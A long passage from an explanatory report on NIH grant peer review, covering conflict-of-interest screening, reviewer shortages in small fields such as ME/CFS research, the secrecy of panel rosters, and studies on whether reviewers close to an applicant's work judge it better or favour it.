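There isn't much data on how well this kind of screening works. *Frequency and Type of Conflicts of Interest in the Peer Review* (Gallo, Lemaster and Glisson, 2015) examined one year of records from a program outside NIH. All three researchers worked at the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for government and private funders and had reviewed the applications for an unnamed funder. Eight panels reviewed 282 applications for biomedical grants of $300,000 to $900,000, and the analysis covered 94 reviewers who attended in person.

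AIBS first ruled out anyone whom an application listed as key personnel, a collaborator or a consultant. The remaining reviewers declared their conflicts on a form with seven categories. Staff searched the reviewers' CVs for the applicants' names and institutions, and searched the applications for the reviewers' names and institutions. They found conflicts that reviewers hadn't reported:

| Type of conflict | Reviewers reported | Staff found |
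|---|---|---|
| Same institution | 0 | 21 |
| Collaboration | 19 | 21 |
| Other, such as a personal connection | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 43 |

Staff found 65 percent of the 66 conflicts. All 66 were minor enough that the reviewer could stay on the panel and skip that application. About 20 percent of applications had at least one reviewer with a conflict, and 39 percent of reviewers had a conflict with at least one application.

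The 65 percent figure probably makes reviewers look worse than they were. In nearly half of the conflicts that staff found, the reviewer and an applicant worked at the same institution. Reviewers' employers were on their CVs, so they can't have hoped to hide these conflicts. They may have thought that the conflicts didn't matter or that AIBS already knew. Excluding those cases, reviewers reported 23 of 45 conflicts. But they still failed to report about half of their collaborations, and those omissions are harder to excuse. Gallo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers had forgotten, misunderstood the rules, thought the risk was small or wanted to help their collaborators.

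The study covers one program in one year, and AIBS looked back only two years for collaborations, while NIH looks back three. Its results still allow a rough estimate of the conflicts an SRO might face. On the average AIBS application, just under 2 percent of the panel had a conflict. NIH meetings after the 2025 shutdown averaged about 33 reviewers and 50 applications, so the same rate would produce about 30 conflicts per meeting. If reviewers reported only 35 percent of them, the SRO would have to find about 20. The number could be higher in a narrow specialty where more people have worked together.

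Junior reviewers made up 36 percent of the AIBS reviewers but had 55 percent of the conflicts, while mid-level reviewers made up 30 percent of the reviewers and had 8 percent of the conflicts. If NIH reviewers were similar, CSR's shift from full professors toward associate professors might reduce conflicts, but a sample of 94 reviewers is too small to say so with confidence.

Gallo and colleagues found no financial conflicts, but the CVs generally didn't list consulting fees or stock, so staff had almost no way to find a financial interest that a reviewer left out. They recommended that funders require this information in a standard format. They also pointed out that an earlier study found a median conflict rate of 13 percent on panels advising regulators on medical products, where experts have more ties to industry, compared with 1.4 percent in their own study.

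### Rivals, friends and feuds

Searching CVs can reveal that two scientists share an employer or wrote a paper together, but NIH has to rely on reviewers to report that the two are close friends, that they dislike each other, or that one has spent a career defending a theory the other wants to disprove. NIH's *Reviewer Guidance on Conflict of Interest Assessment*, a one-page chart, includes close personal friends among the people whose applications a reviewer may not be able to judge, but it doesn't define how close a friend has to be.

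Researchers had paid little attention to grant review by 2012. That year, *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, a French study, reported only five abstracts on the subject at the International Congress on Peer Review since 2001.

NIH knows about rivalry between reviewers and applicants and generally allows it. The 2026 guidance says that working in the same scientific area isn't normally a conflict. NIH's 2020 page *Answers for Applicants* likewise warned applicants who wanted to name someone with a conflict that being competitors is "NOT a compelling reason." NIH was somewhat more open to such complaints in 2005, when its information sheet said that "longstanding scientific or personal differences" with an applicant might be a conflict. The 2026 guidance doesn't list such differences, so a reviewer with a long-running feud now falls under the general rule that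 people who can't be objective should tell the SRO.

NIH has a good practical reason not to ban an applicant's competitors from reviewing. The people who understand an application best often work on the same problem, so a ban would remove many of the best-informed reviewers and perhaps leave some applications with none.

NIH does restrict reviewers when the competition is direct. When an institute set aside money for a particular topic and invited applications for it, the 2012 policy barred a scientist with a major role in one application from reviewing any of the others without a waiver. In an ordinary round, the same scientist could review a competitor's proposal while a different panel reviewed their own, even though both proposals might compete for money from the same institute.

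Spotila, writing for the patient group #MEAction, asked NIH what would stop a reviewer who stays in the meeting from sinking competitors' applications. Richard Nakamura, a former director of CSR, answered that SROs and chairs learn to notice when "a single reviewer is out of step with the others" and get the panel to discuss why. He said NIH also encourages reviewers to speak up if they see someone trying to skew a review.

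That probably works against a crude attempt to hurt a competitor's application during the discussion, when dozens of people are listening and one vote barely moves the average. It works less well against a rival who scores an application slightly too harshly and gives plausible scientific reasons. It may not work at all when a rival's harsh preliminary score keeps an application from being discussed.

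## What happens when every qualified reviewer knows or competes with the applicant?

When a reviewer in a large field has a conflict of interest, the scientific review officer (SRO) asks someone else. A small field may have no other qualified reviewers, and NIH then has to choose between people who know the applicants and people who lack expertise in the subject.

### How a field runs out of reviewers

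As a hypothetical example, suppose a field has 60 experts and one panel receives ten applications from it, each with four experts in major roles and no expert on more than one. NIH bars all 40 of them from the meeting, which leaves 20. If 40 percent of those 20 have some tie to a given application, such as a recent joint paper, 12 could review it. If a third of those 12 accept the SRO's invitation, the application has four possible reviewers, one more than the three NIH usually assigns.

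Now suppose the field has 50 experts and nothing else changes:

| | 60 experts | 50 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Left after NIH bars the 40 applicants | 20 | 10 |
| Of those, no tie to a given application | 12 | 6 |
| Of those, willing to serve | 4 | 2 |

The smaller field has a sixth fewer people but half as many available reviewers, because the applicants rule out 40 people in each field. Under these assumptions, the SRO needs at least 55 experts to find three reviewers for each application.

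The 40 percent figure is pessimistic. In the AIBS records that Gallo and colleagues studied, just under 2 percent of the panel had a conflict with the average application, though AIBS had already removed the people named in the applications. At 2 percent, the larger field supplies six or seven reviewers per application and the smaller one supplies three. The smaller field therefore has barely enough reviewers even when few people have ties to the applicant, and most of the shortage comes from barring the applicants themselves. Finding a way to let applicants review other people's work helps more than loosening the rules on co-authors and former students.

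Real fields are more complicated than this. The same few people often appear on several applications, which leaves more experts free to serve but gives each of them more ties. Applications also include collaborators from other fields, whose absence doesn't weaken the panel.

### Ways around the shortage

NIH usually convenes a special emphasis panel. The SRO chooses its members after seeing the applications, so only that round's applicants are excluded. A scientist who applies in February misses the June meeting that reviews the application, but can serve in the fall unless they have applied again. However, this round's reviewers are often next round's applicants, and they know it. A recurring panel that repeatedly draws on the same few dozen people also starts to look like a standing section without term limits. And because regular members' own applications go to a different panel, the people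 in a small field who review most often may have their work judged by the panels that know the subject least.

The SRO can also add one or two specialists to a standing section as temporary reviewers. This works well when the section only occasionally gets an application from the small field. But most of the panel can't check what the specialists tell them, so a specialist who is a friend or rival of the applicant has more influence than usual.

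Mail reviewers are a weaker form of the same remedy. They write critiques and give preliminary scores but don't attend the meeting or cast final votes. NIH checks their conflicts mainly against the applications they evaluate, so it can use people whose conflicts with other applications would make it awkward for them to attend. But they still can't review for a panel that is considering an application in which they have a major role, so mail review doesn't bring applicants back into the pool. The panel also can't question the person who knows most about the proposal.

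Experts from neighboring fields have fewer ties to the applicant and usually no stake in which group wins. A statistician can spot a badly designed trial for any disease. But outside experts may not know which results the field has already discarded, or what counts as good preliminary data in a field that has never had much funding.

Another option is to send some applications to a different panel, as NIH routinely does for standing members. NIH's list of special panels meeting in the fall of 2026 included at least 11 labeled "Member Conflict," on broad subjects such as visual processes and cardiac sciences. Heart research probably has enough qualified people for a second panel, but in a field with only one panel, the second consists mostly of experts from neighboring fields.

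NIH could go further and split a small field's applications between two panels. In the invented field of 50, each panel would review five applications and have to bar only 20 people. Of the remaining 30, 18 would have no tie to a given application and six would serve, three times as many as before. The conflict rules seem to allow this in an ordinary round. But the applicants in each panel would be judging the applicants in the other at about the same time, so they could trade favors without discussing it, or punish each other. NIH policy prohibits this arrangement when the agency has set aside money for a particular topic.

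NIH also treats parts of a large institution as separate employers. Harvard's affiliated hospitals, for example, count as separate from one another. Investigators paid by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder with scientists at many universities, can review each other's applications if they don't work in the same part of the same university. According to NIH, when HHS proposed this exception, one commenter strongly supported it because it would widen the reviewer pool. The exception helps most when a field's experts are concentrated in a few big universities, and does little when 30 universities have one expert each, since hardly any of those experts has a colleague among the applicants.

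### The Director's waiver

If none of this is enough, the NIH Director can let a scientist with a conflict take part. For a real conflict, the HHS regulation requires that there be "no other practical means for securing appropriate expert advice" on the application and that the conflict be "not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity" of that advice. For an apparent conflict, it requires only that the review would be difficult or impractical without the scientist and that their taking part wouldn't impair the review's integrity.

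The regulation also allows a narrower waiver for contract proposals. If a reviewer has a conflict with one proposal and nobody else has their expertise, the Director can let them review the competing proposals but not that one.

The smaller the field, the easier it is to show that there is no other practical source of advice. But ties in a very small field also tend to be closer, which makes it harder to argue that they don't matter. An SRO from outside the field may have to ask people in it how close two of their colleagues are.

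Under the 2012 policy, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, who oversees outside grants, makes the decision and can't delegate it further. The SRO, or another official the institute designates, must justify the request in writing and get approval before the meeting. NIH said it would consider only two kinds of conflict: ties between one reviewer and one application, and recent papers with many authors.

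NIH doesn't seem to publish how many waivers it grants or refuses, but the procedure gives some reason to think the number is small. An SRO with a deadline can either write to a senior official to defend using a conflicted expert or invite an unconflicted scientist from a neighboring field, which is much easier. If SROs usually choose the second option, a shortage of unconflicted experts leads to panels with fewer experts on the subject, which outsiders can detect only if they can see the rosters.

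### Who reviews ME/CFS research

Someone did get the panel rosters for one small field, research on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a long-term illness of unknown cause that leaves many patients unable to work. No NIH institute has sole responsibility for ME/CFS, and most applications on it go to one recurring special emphasis panel. *The Peer Review Process for All Applications*, an NIH page from 2008, described that panel as "assembled afresh" three times a year to suit the applications received.

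Jennie Spotila, the former lawyer and advocate who asked NIH about reviewers undermining their competitors' applications, obtained the panel rosters under the Freedom of Information Act. She summarized them in *The NIH is thwarting research on a poorly understood yet serious condition*, published by the health news site STAT on January 10, 2019. Experts on ME/CFS made up 15 percent of the panelists from 2000 to 2010, an average of 63 percent from 2011 to 2017, and 37 percent in 2018. Spotila has a stake in the subject because she has ME/CFS and had worked on an application that NIH didn't fund in a 2017 competition for research on the illness.

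She counted reviewers as experts if, when they served, they had published at least one paper on ME/CFS or held an NIH grant to study it. She called this a very low bar. Those who met it included a scientist who had published on a virus once suspected of causing the illness and then left the field, and a pelvic pain specialist who had co-written one paper with fellow members of an advisory committee. The real share of specialists was therefore probably lower than her figures. But her definition also excluded virologists who study herpes viruses, which some researchers suspect of a role in the illness, and they may have been good judges of a virology proposal. Her measure shows reviewers' familiarity with ME/CFS and only indirectly their competence to judge a particular application.

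The full analysis appeared a month later in Tuller and Spotila (2019), *Trial By Error*, a blog post in which the public health researcher David Tuller reprinted Spotila's work. It covers 62 meetings and 327 reviewers, and it counts a person once for each meeting they served at, which is presumably why some of its percentages differ from those in STAT.

| | January 2000 to October 2010 | November 2010 to December 2018 |
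|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 36 | 26 |
| Average reviewers per meeting | 17 | 9 |
| Seats held by ME/CFS experts | 11% | 61% |
| Meetings with no ME/CFS expert | 8 | 0 |
| Seats held by specialists in psychology, sleep, or the face and jaw | 45.5% | 14.7% |

Spotila found no document explaining this abrupt change, but the panel's subject changed in the same month. Until then it had also reviewed applications on fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and sometimes on disorders of the jaw joint. An older description of the panel, *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome/ Fibromyalgia Syndrome Special Emphasis Panel*, also lists other chronic illnesses that affect several parts of the body. A dentist on that panel might have been there to review a jaw application and been well qualified to do so. Removing the other diseases therefore accounts for part of the jump from 11 to 61 percent, and the figures can't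 show how often a non-expert was assigned to an ME/CFS application. Still, the panel met eight times with no ME/CFS expert, and at those meetings it could hardly have given an ME/CFS application an informed review.

Spotila gave examples of what outsiders may miss. Researchers have defined ME/CFS in several ways, each requiring different symptoms, and an independent panel urged NIH to abandon one of the definitions. A reviewer who didn't know this might not notice that a proposal relied on that definition. Cancer and heart disease researchers may also expect data from large studies at several hospitals, which ME/CFS researchers have never had the money to run.

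Outsiders can also be hostile. Ian Lipkin, a prominent virus researcher at Columbia University, said that a reviewer of one of his applications in 2014 had called the illness psychosomatic. Spotila pointed out in an earlier article that a study section other than the ME/CFS panel might have reviewed that application. According to Health Rising's *NIH Right After All?*, a 2016 post on a patient-run site, a different panel did review an application from Ron Davis, another well-known researcher, which also did badly. If both applications went to other panels, the poor reviews are evidence of what happens when a small field's applications are reviewed outside it.

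### The same people again and again

As the panel included more experts, it relied more on a few of them. Over the 19 years, 94 people, or 29 percent of the reviewers, filled 64 percent of the seats. Thirty-five experts filled 89 percent of the expert seats, and four of them served a total of 49 times. The psychologist Fred Friedberg served most often, at 15 times. Spotila worried that a psychologist would struggle to evaluate proposals in immunology or computational biology, and that one person's preferences could shape what NIH funds.

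None of them served very much by NIH's usual standard. Friedberg attended 15 meetings over as many as 19 years, only slightly more than a standing member attends in one four-year term. Based on these meetings alone, everyone on this panel would have been in the lowest group in CSR's count of heavy service.

But each member of such a small panel has more influence. Seven people served at each of the two 2015 meetings that Spotila listed, and three people served at both. If three of seven members review each application, the average member is an assigned reviewer on 43 percent of them. Changing one vote from a 2 to a 5 also worsens the final score by about four points on a panel of seven, compared with about one point on a panel of 30, and four points can decide whether NIH funds the project.

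It's not clear whether expert panels were better or worse for applicants. Spotila calculated that NIH funded 25 percent of ME/CFS applications from 2011 to 2016, which was above the average for all applications. Health Rising learned from a separate freedom of information request that the panel received 60 applications from 2013 to early 2016. It estimated that there were about 20 new grants over roughly that period, though some may have come through other panels, and concluded that the field's main problem was now too few applications, not bias.

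We can't tell from the success rate whether experts recognized good work that outsiders had undervalued or were generous to colleagues who would soon be reviewing them. The rate also leaves out any scientists who didn't apply because they expected an unfair hearing. Spotila disagreed with NIH's view that researchers simply needed to send in more good applications, because she thought NIH's own practices discouraged them.

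The number of applications then fell. Health Rising reported 30 in 2012, 26 in 2015 and 13 in 2016. The three panels that met between July 2017 and April 2018 received 12 in total, apparently not counting the special competition of 2017. In 2019 the panel had received nine by November 12, according to Health Rising.

The share of experts fell, even though fewer applications should have meant fewer experts with conflicts. In April 2018 the panel had one expert and seven others. Spotila couldn't explain the drop. She noted that one SRO had overseen all of the recent panels with a minority of experts, which fits with how much freedom SROs have in recruiting. Research centers may also have contributed, because in 2017 NIH funded large ones that brought many of the field's scientists together, and new collaborations count as conflicts for three years. The panels are also so small that two or three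 refusals could change the percentage a lot.

### The 2017 competition

The shortage was worst when the most money was available. From 2008 to 2016, NIH spent an average of $5.1 million a year on ME/CFS. In 2017 it set aside money for a group of research centers and a center to manage their data, raising its total for the year to almost $14 million. The week before the review panel met that July, Spotila reported that ten groups had applied for two or three research center grants. She later reported that the panel had 15 proposals, which presumably include bids for the data center.

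The field was about as small as the invented one. Over 19 years, 58 people who met Spotila's loose definition of an expert served on the panel, though there may be other experts who never served. If each of the 15 proposals had named just four experts, with no repeats, 60 people would have been barred from reviewing. Proposals for research centers usually name many more than four.

Nine of the field's best-known researchers were missing from the 26-member panel, reportedly because they had applied. They included Maureen Hanson of Cornell, one of the four experts who had served most often, and Jarred Younger of the University of Alabama, who had served at both 2015 meetings. NIH had lost some of its regular reviewers when it most needed them. The roster changed several times, and 37 percent of the final members were experts. Spotila thought the conflict rules had probably excluded many other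 experts.

Several of the remaining experts had published or collaborated with applicants, in some cases more than three years earlier, and one worked at the same institution as an applicant. Under the out-of-room rule, they could still score applications competing with those of the people they knew.

Richard Nakamura, then director of CSR, told Spotila that SROs explained the conflict rules before and during every meeting. But he acknowledged that "any knowledge of a field or the researchers in it" could bring some bias, and said NIH aimed to minimize conflicts.

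His answer was candid, and probably the only realistic one. His other safeguard was that the panel would press any reviewer whose scores differed from the others'. That works only if the other members know enough to tell a biased specialist from one who has noticed something they missed. On this panel, almost two-thirds of the members had never published on ME/CFS or held an NIH grant to study it. Outsiders also couldn't check how NIH had applied the rules, because it doesn't disclose who had to leave the room.

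NIH (2017) announced the winners on September 27, about two months after the panel met. They were three research centers and a data center, according to the patient group #MEAction's 2020 report, *NIH Is Not Advancing ME/CFS Research*.

### Keeping the names secret

Spotila's analysis took years because NIH didn't want to release the rosters. In 2012 a CSR official told her that the center no longer posted them because of threats to previous reviewers, and suggested that she file a freedom of information request. NIH denied the request, but she appealed and in 2014 obtained both the rosters and NIH's evidence of the threats, which she described in *The Death Threat Myth Exposed* (Spotila, 2021).

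Myra McClure, a virologist at Imperial College London, was due to serve on an NIH review panel on February 22, 2011. Earlier that month she told the panel's scientific review officer that she had received a couple of nasty calls from the United States. One caller, who said he was a newspaper reporter, warned her that extremists were getting guns and planned to march on NIH to look for her and others who might stop ME/CFS funding. McClure withdrew, writing that she was too busy to put up with what she called bullying and intimidation. The newspaper told an official at NIH's Center for Scientific Review that it had no reporter by that name. NIH canceled the meeting and held it a month later with a new panel, without incident.

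Spotila argues that NIH turned one crank call into "threats" against "reviewers," and the documents she describes support her. Her claim that the call wasn't a death threat is less important. When a stranger using a false name tells a scientist that armed people may come looking for her, an agency has good reason to be careful for a while. But that doesn't justify hiding the roster of every later meeting, especially after the next one was peaceful.

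Even after Spotila's appeal succeeded, NIH made her file a new request for each roster until an official intervened in 2016. By 2020 CSR had stopped sharing the names again, according to #MEAction. In March 2021 Vicky Whittemore, an NIH official who works on ME/CFS, repeated the story of the death threats at a public briefing. When Spotila asked for details, Whittemore said she had heard the story from someone who had since left NIH and had never known any specifics. A week after the briefing she apologized and said she had been wrong to bring it up.

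Whittemore also gave a better reason. Many special panels review only a handful of applications, so an applicant who saw the roster could easily work out who had written the critiques. The roster of a 33-member panel reveals little about who wrote a critique, but if a panel has seven members and only one virologist, an applicant in virology can make a good guess. Reviewers who expect the applicant to judge their own proposals in four months may then soften their criticism. So NIH has the strongest case for secrecy in the fields where outsiders have the most reason to want to know who is on the panel.

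NIH's solution is an aggregate roster, which combines the members of many special panels into one list. Spotila objects that the panels are federal advisory committees and that the law requires NIH to make their members' names public. The HHS regulation makes panel documents available only as far as the freedom of information, advisory committee and privacy laws provide. An aggregate list publishes the names, but readers can't use it to count the ME/CFS experts on a panel or identify repeat reviewers.

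As a compromise, NIH could publish a list of everyone who had served on the ME/CFS panel in the past three years, without saying at which meetings. The list would cover about nine meetings, so applicants would find it harder to identify their reviewers, but outsiders could still judge whether the panel as a whole had enough expertise. To show how often each person had served, NIH would also have to give the number of meetings next to each name.

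### The panel in 2026 and other small fields

The ME/CFS panel still exists, with its latest meeting scheduled for October 16, 2026, and works much as it did in 2008. According to NIH's current description of the panel, *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, NIH recruits members each round to fit the applications and lists them only on the aggregate roster of a larger group of panels. The description includes 19 disciplines that the panel may need, from virology to occupational therapy. A panel of the size Spotila found could cover only a few at a time.

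There is now less work to review. One of the research centers has closed, and NIH's funding for the disease has fallen to about $10 million a year, less than before the pandemic, according to Health Rising. With less money to attract new scientists, the pool of future reviewers will probably shrink too.

The October 2026 list of special panels includes other areas that must have the same difficulty. One panel was to review applications for the National Primate Research Centers, a competition open only to certain institutions. NIH supports only a handful of these centers, and many of the people who know how to run one work at the other centers.

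Another panel, on October 27, was to consider small exploratory studies of rare diseases. It covers many tiny fields in one meeting, and its reviewers presumably have more in common in their methods than in the diseases they study. This gets around the shortage, since hardly anyone on the panel will be a rival of any particular applicant. But NIH did roughly the same with ME/CFS before 2010, when the disease shared a panel with fibromyalgia and jaw disorders and some meetings had nobody who had worked on ME/CFS.

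## Do reviewers close to an applicant's work judge it better or favour it?

The ME/CFS panels don't show whether specialists judge their own field better or favor it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li tried to measure both effects using almost 100,000 NIH applications. She concluded that reviewers know more about projects in their own area but also favor them, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighs the harm from their favoritism.

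Some other researchers have found that close reviewers are harsher than average, and others that they reward weaker scientists. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies define "close".

### When is biased advice worth taking?

Li set out the model behind the analysis in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an earlier draft of the article. In the model, a committee relies on one reviewer's advice to decide whether to fund an application. Neither knows the project's true quality, but the reviewer has an estimate of it, which is more precise if the project is in the reviewer's own area. If the committee turns the project down, it can spend the money on an alternative worth U.

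A reviewer with no stake recommends the project if its expected quality is above a threshold, U. A reviewer whose own work is related gets an extra benefit, B, if the committee funds the project, whatever its quality, and so recommends anything with an expected quality above U − B.

For example, suppose a committee has 100 applications from one field, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and U is 60. A related reviewer can tell each application's exact value, while an unrelated reviewer can only tell whether it is in the better or worse half.

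| Reviewer | Projects recommended | Their average value | Total gain over spending the money elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, B = 0 | 40 | 80 | 800 |
| Related, B = 10 | 50 | 75 | 750 |
| Unrelated | 50 | 75 | 750 |
| Related, B = 20 | 60 | 70 | 600 |
| Related, B = 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Related, B = 50 | 90 | 55 | −450 |

If B is 10, the related reviewer lets through ten projects worth between 50 and 60. The committee then does as well as it would with the unrelated reviewer, who is unbiased but less informed. It should prefer the related reviewer if B is below 10 and the unrelated reviewer if B is above 10.

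The advice becomes worthless when B reaches 40, because the recommended projects are then worth 60 on average, and the committee could get that by spending the money elsewhere. If B is 50, following the advice is worse than spending the money elsewhere, so the committee ignores it. Asking the reviewer for more detail wouldn't help, since someone who wants a project funded will say whatever gets it funded. The committee then knows only that the average project in this field is worth 50, so it funds none of them. That includes the 40 projects that deserved money, so a strongly biased reviewer can do a lot of harm to good scientists in their own field.

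Study sections are more complicated than Li's model, because no application depends on one reviewer's advice. Li got the same pattern when she assumed that the committee couldn't tell which reviewers were related. But the committee in her model still knows how large the bias, B, is, and real panel members can only guess how biased their colleagues are.

The model makes a prediction that she could test. Bias should raise a related applicant's chances whether the application is good or bad, while better knowledge should raise them if the application is good and lower them if it is bad.

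### Comparing applicants at the same meeting

Li collected 93,558 R01 applications that standing study sections reviewed between 1992 and 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. Applicants can't easily manipulate this measure, as they could if it counted their own citations of reviewers. She didn't use co-authorship or a shared employer, because NIH's conflict rules already kept reviewers with those ties out of the discussion. Her results therefore describe the ties left after recusal.

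A simple comparison would be misleading because reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists, who also tend to write good applications. In the raw data, each additional related standing member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding. Controlling for applicants' characteristics, including their earlier publications and grants, reduced this to 1.5 points.

To remove more of the remaining difference in quality, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of standing members. Suppose two reviewers have cited each of two applicants. Both reviewers who cited the first applicant are standing members, but one who cited the second is temporary. The two applicants are probably about equally good, and she found that applicants in this position had similar records and similar applications.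 But the reviewers who cited the first applicant have more influence. Standing members typically took eight to ten applications each, against one or two for temporary reviewers, who often missed the votes on everything else.

She checked this by following almost 5,000 people who had served as both standing and temporary members. Applicants they had cited did better at meetings where these reviewers were standing members. With the number of reviewers who had cited an applicant held equal, each additional standing member among them raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1 percent of the average chance. Most of what looked like favoritism in the raw data therefore probably reflected the quality of the applications.

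This comparison measures the effect of giving a related reviewer more power, which isn't quite the same as the effect of having one on the panel at all. She also compared the same applicant's results at meetings with different numbers of related reviewers, and the findings were similar.

### How large the two effects are

In the published version, an additional related standing member raised an application's chance of funding by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on what Li controlled for, from an average of 21.4 percent. These members' extra knowledge also made panels respond more strongly to quality. When one reviewer had cited the applicant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the application's quality raised its chance of funding by 1.6 points if that reviewer was a standing member, compared with 0.7 points if the reviewer was temporary.

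The best applications got nearly all of the benefit from related standing members. In the highest-quality quarter, each related member added a little under two points after adjusting for the applicant's track record. In the lowest quarter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the model, in which favoritism helps a weak application and better knowledge hurts it, so the two can roughly cancel out.

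She then simulated what NIH would have funded if panels had treated applicants related to standing members as though they were unrelated. About 2,500 applications changed status. The simulation kept the number of grants fixed, so around 1,250 projects, about 5 percent of the 24,404 grants, would have lost their funding to another 1,250. The new set of grants had about 3 percent fewer citations.

The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes this 3 percent as the loss if NIH excluded closely linked researchers from the process. But the simulation kept every reviewer on the panel and removed only the extra effect of being related to standing members. More than three-quarters of the funded applicants had at least one related reviewer, so an actual ban would have removed a large part of many panels. The loss might have been much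 bigger than 3 percent, or smaller if NIH had found good replacements.

The gain from expertise is also small compared with the differences between panels. In the 2013 draft, Li estimated that a one standard deviation improvement in quality raised an application's chances of funding by 6.3 percent at the median study section and by 13.3 percent at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of sections, better applications were less likely to be funded. Ignoring reviewers who had cited the applicant would have lowered the median figure from 6.3 to 4.7 percent.

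### Are citations a good measure of quality?

These findings depend on how Li measured quality. She needed a measure that also worked for rejected applications, so she used papers based on the applicants' preliminary results. R01 applicants usually have this work nearly finished when they apply, and they tend to publish it whether or not NIH funds them. For each application, she searched for papers the applicant published within a year of the review that shared words with the application's title, then counted later citations to them. For example, she could match an application on traumatic brain injury and marrow stromal cells to a paper on treating brain injury in rats with those cells.

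A grant could still have improved the papers directly, which would make funded applications look better than they were. To check, she compared applications that had the same score at the same meeting but different funding outcomes because some institutes had more money than others. The funded ones didn't have more citations.

A bigger weakness of the measure is that, in the published version, only about 14 percent of applications had any matched citations. The rest all count as zero, though many must have led to worthwhile papers that the word matching missed. So her results mostly show how well panels picked out a minority of visibly successful projects, and are much weaker evidence of how they ranked everything else.

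Citations also reflect popularity. If a whole scientific community overrates its established members, it will cite them more, and a panel that favors them will look as if it judged well. Her design reduces this problem by comparing applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, but it can't correct for a prejudice the whole field shares. Citations also don't measure whether a project helped patients or brought new people into a field, which NIH may also care about.

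Another objection is that reviewers may recognize valuable work in their own area that other scientists haven't yet appreciated, which would look like bias when measured by citations. She replied that, if so, funding would follow citations less closely for related applicants, whereas it followed them more closely. That's a good answer for the typical case, though it doesn't rule out a few neglected projects whose value only insiders could see.

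These results don't transfer easily to a small field. The study covered standing sections, which averaged 30 reviewers, two of whom had cited the average applicant. In a special emphasis panel for a small field, most of the specialists might have cited most of the applicants, and each grant would affect their own prospects more. B could be much larger there, and in the model the advice gets worse as B grows.

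Bias can also do damage that a comparison of funded grants doesn't capture. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports Li's concern that scientists who expect a panel to be biased against them will put less effort into their research and applications, and may choose another field. Li nevertheless advised NIH against conflict rules so strict that people who work closely can't review each other, because "you lose too much information." Her data support this for scientists who cite each other, but don't cover recent collaborators, because NIH had already barred them from reviewing each other.

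### Specialists outside NIH

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of closeness. The researchers examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder that helped pay for the study. They used a language model to compare each proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's earlier publications, then tracked the funded projects for at least five years.

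Reviewers' scores were generally poor predictors of a project's later success. But scores from reviewers whose own work closely matched the proposal did predict it, whether success meant publications, citations or attention outside academia. These reviewers also had more influence on the decision. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence too, but their scores didn't predict success any better.

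When the close experts disliked a proposal they were usually right, but they often overestimated the ones they liked. Li's model offers a possible reason. Reviewers with a stake in a field will recommend mediocre projects as well as good ones, so their approval is fairly weak evidence of quality. They reject only projects too weak to support even with that stake, so their rejections are credible. Franzoni and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the cause or whether the experts sincerely overrated the importance of their own subject.

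They could observe results only for projects the foundation funded. To correct for this, they assumed that a reviewer's workload that month affected the funding decision but was unrelated to the quality of the research. This assumption is reasonable, but their estimates depend on it.

Experts on a subject don't always predict better. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects and found that expertise in the field didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Predicting the size of an effect may need less specialized knowledge than judging whether a laboratory's methods will work. A trial registered as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* should give better evidence about grants. Between December 2025 and January 2026, it randomly assigned proposals to reviewers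 to compare the prediction errors of reviewers who knew the subject well with those of reviewers who didn't.

Italy draws the members of its national academic promotion committees by lot, which comes close to this kind of trial. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied the effect of drawing better-published professors. Replacing an average member with one whose record was one standard deviation stronger cut the pass rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 37 percent. It also improved the choices, since the candidates who passed went on to earn more citations and those who failed earned fewer.

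So general distinction helped in Italy, but it didn't help reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Italian committees judged careers and published papers, while grant reviewers have to judge a plan. Serving on the Italian committees also reduced the professors' own research output, and the most productive ones were especially reluctant to volunteer again. Rotating panels regularly need new members, so they could run short of the best reviewers.

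### Reviewers who are harder on their own field

Two studies found that closeness to an applicant's work makes reviewers less generous. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators, who didn't know who the applicants were, gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to very novel ones. Because assignment was random, the closer evaluators can't simply have received worse proposals.

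*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo et al., 2016) checked whether the same thing happened in ordinary review, where reviewers know the applicants' names, using 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise on the topic more highly gave harsher scores, though the seniority of reviewers and applicants also seemed to affect scores.

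An expert can be harsh for good reasons. Someone who has tried a technique knows how it fails, while an outsider may take the applicant's word that it works. Neither study compared the scores with how the research later turned out, so we can't tell whether the specialists were too strict or everyone else was too lenient.

These results don't contradict Li's as much as they seem to. A reviewer who has cited an applicant usually thinks the applicant's work is useful. Another reviewer who knows the topic just as well might never cite the applicant because they think the work is poor. So Li's measure picks out specialists who probably respect the applicant, while Boudreau and Gallo's measures also include specialists who don't.

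The competition also differed from an NIH study section, which compares proposals from several areas, so a reviewer can help their own area by praising everything in it. When all the proposals are about related subjects, praising one does little for the reviewer's area.

### Friends and nominated reviewers

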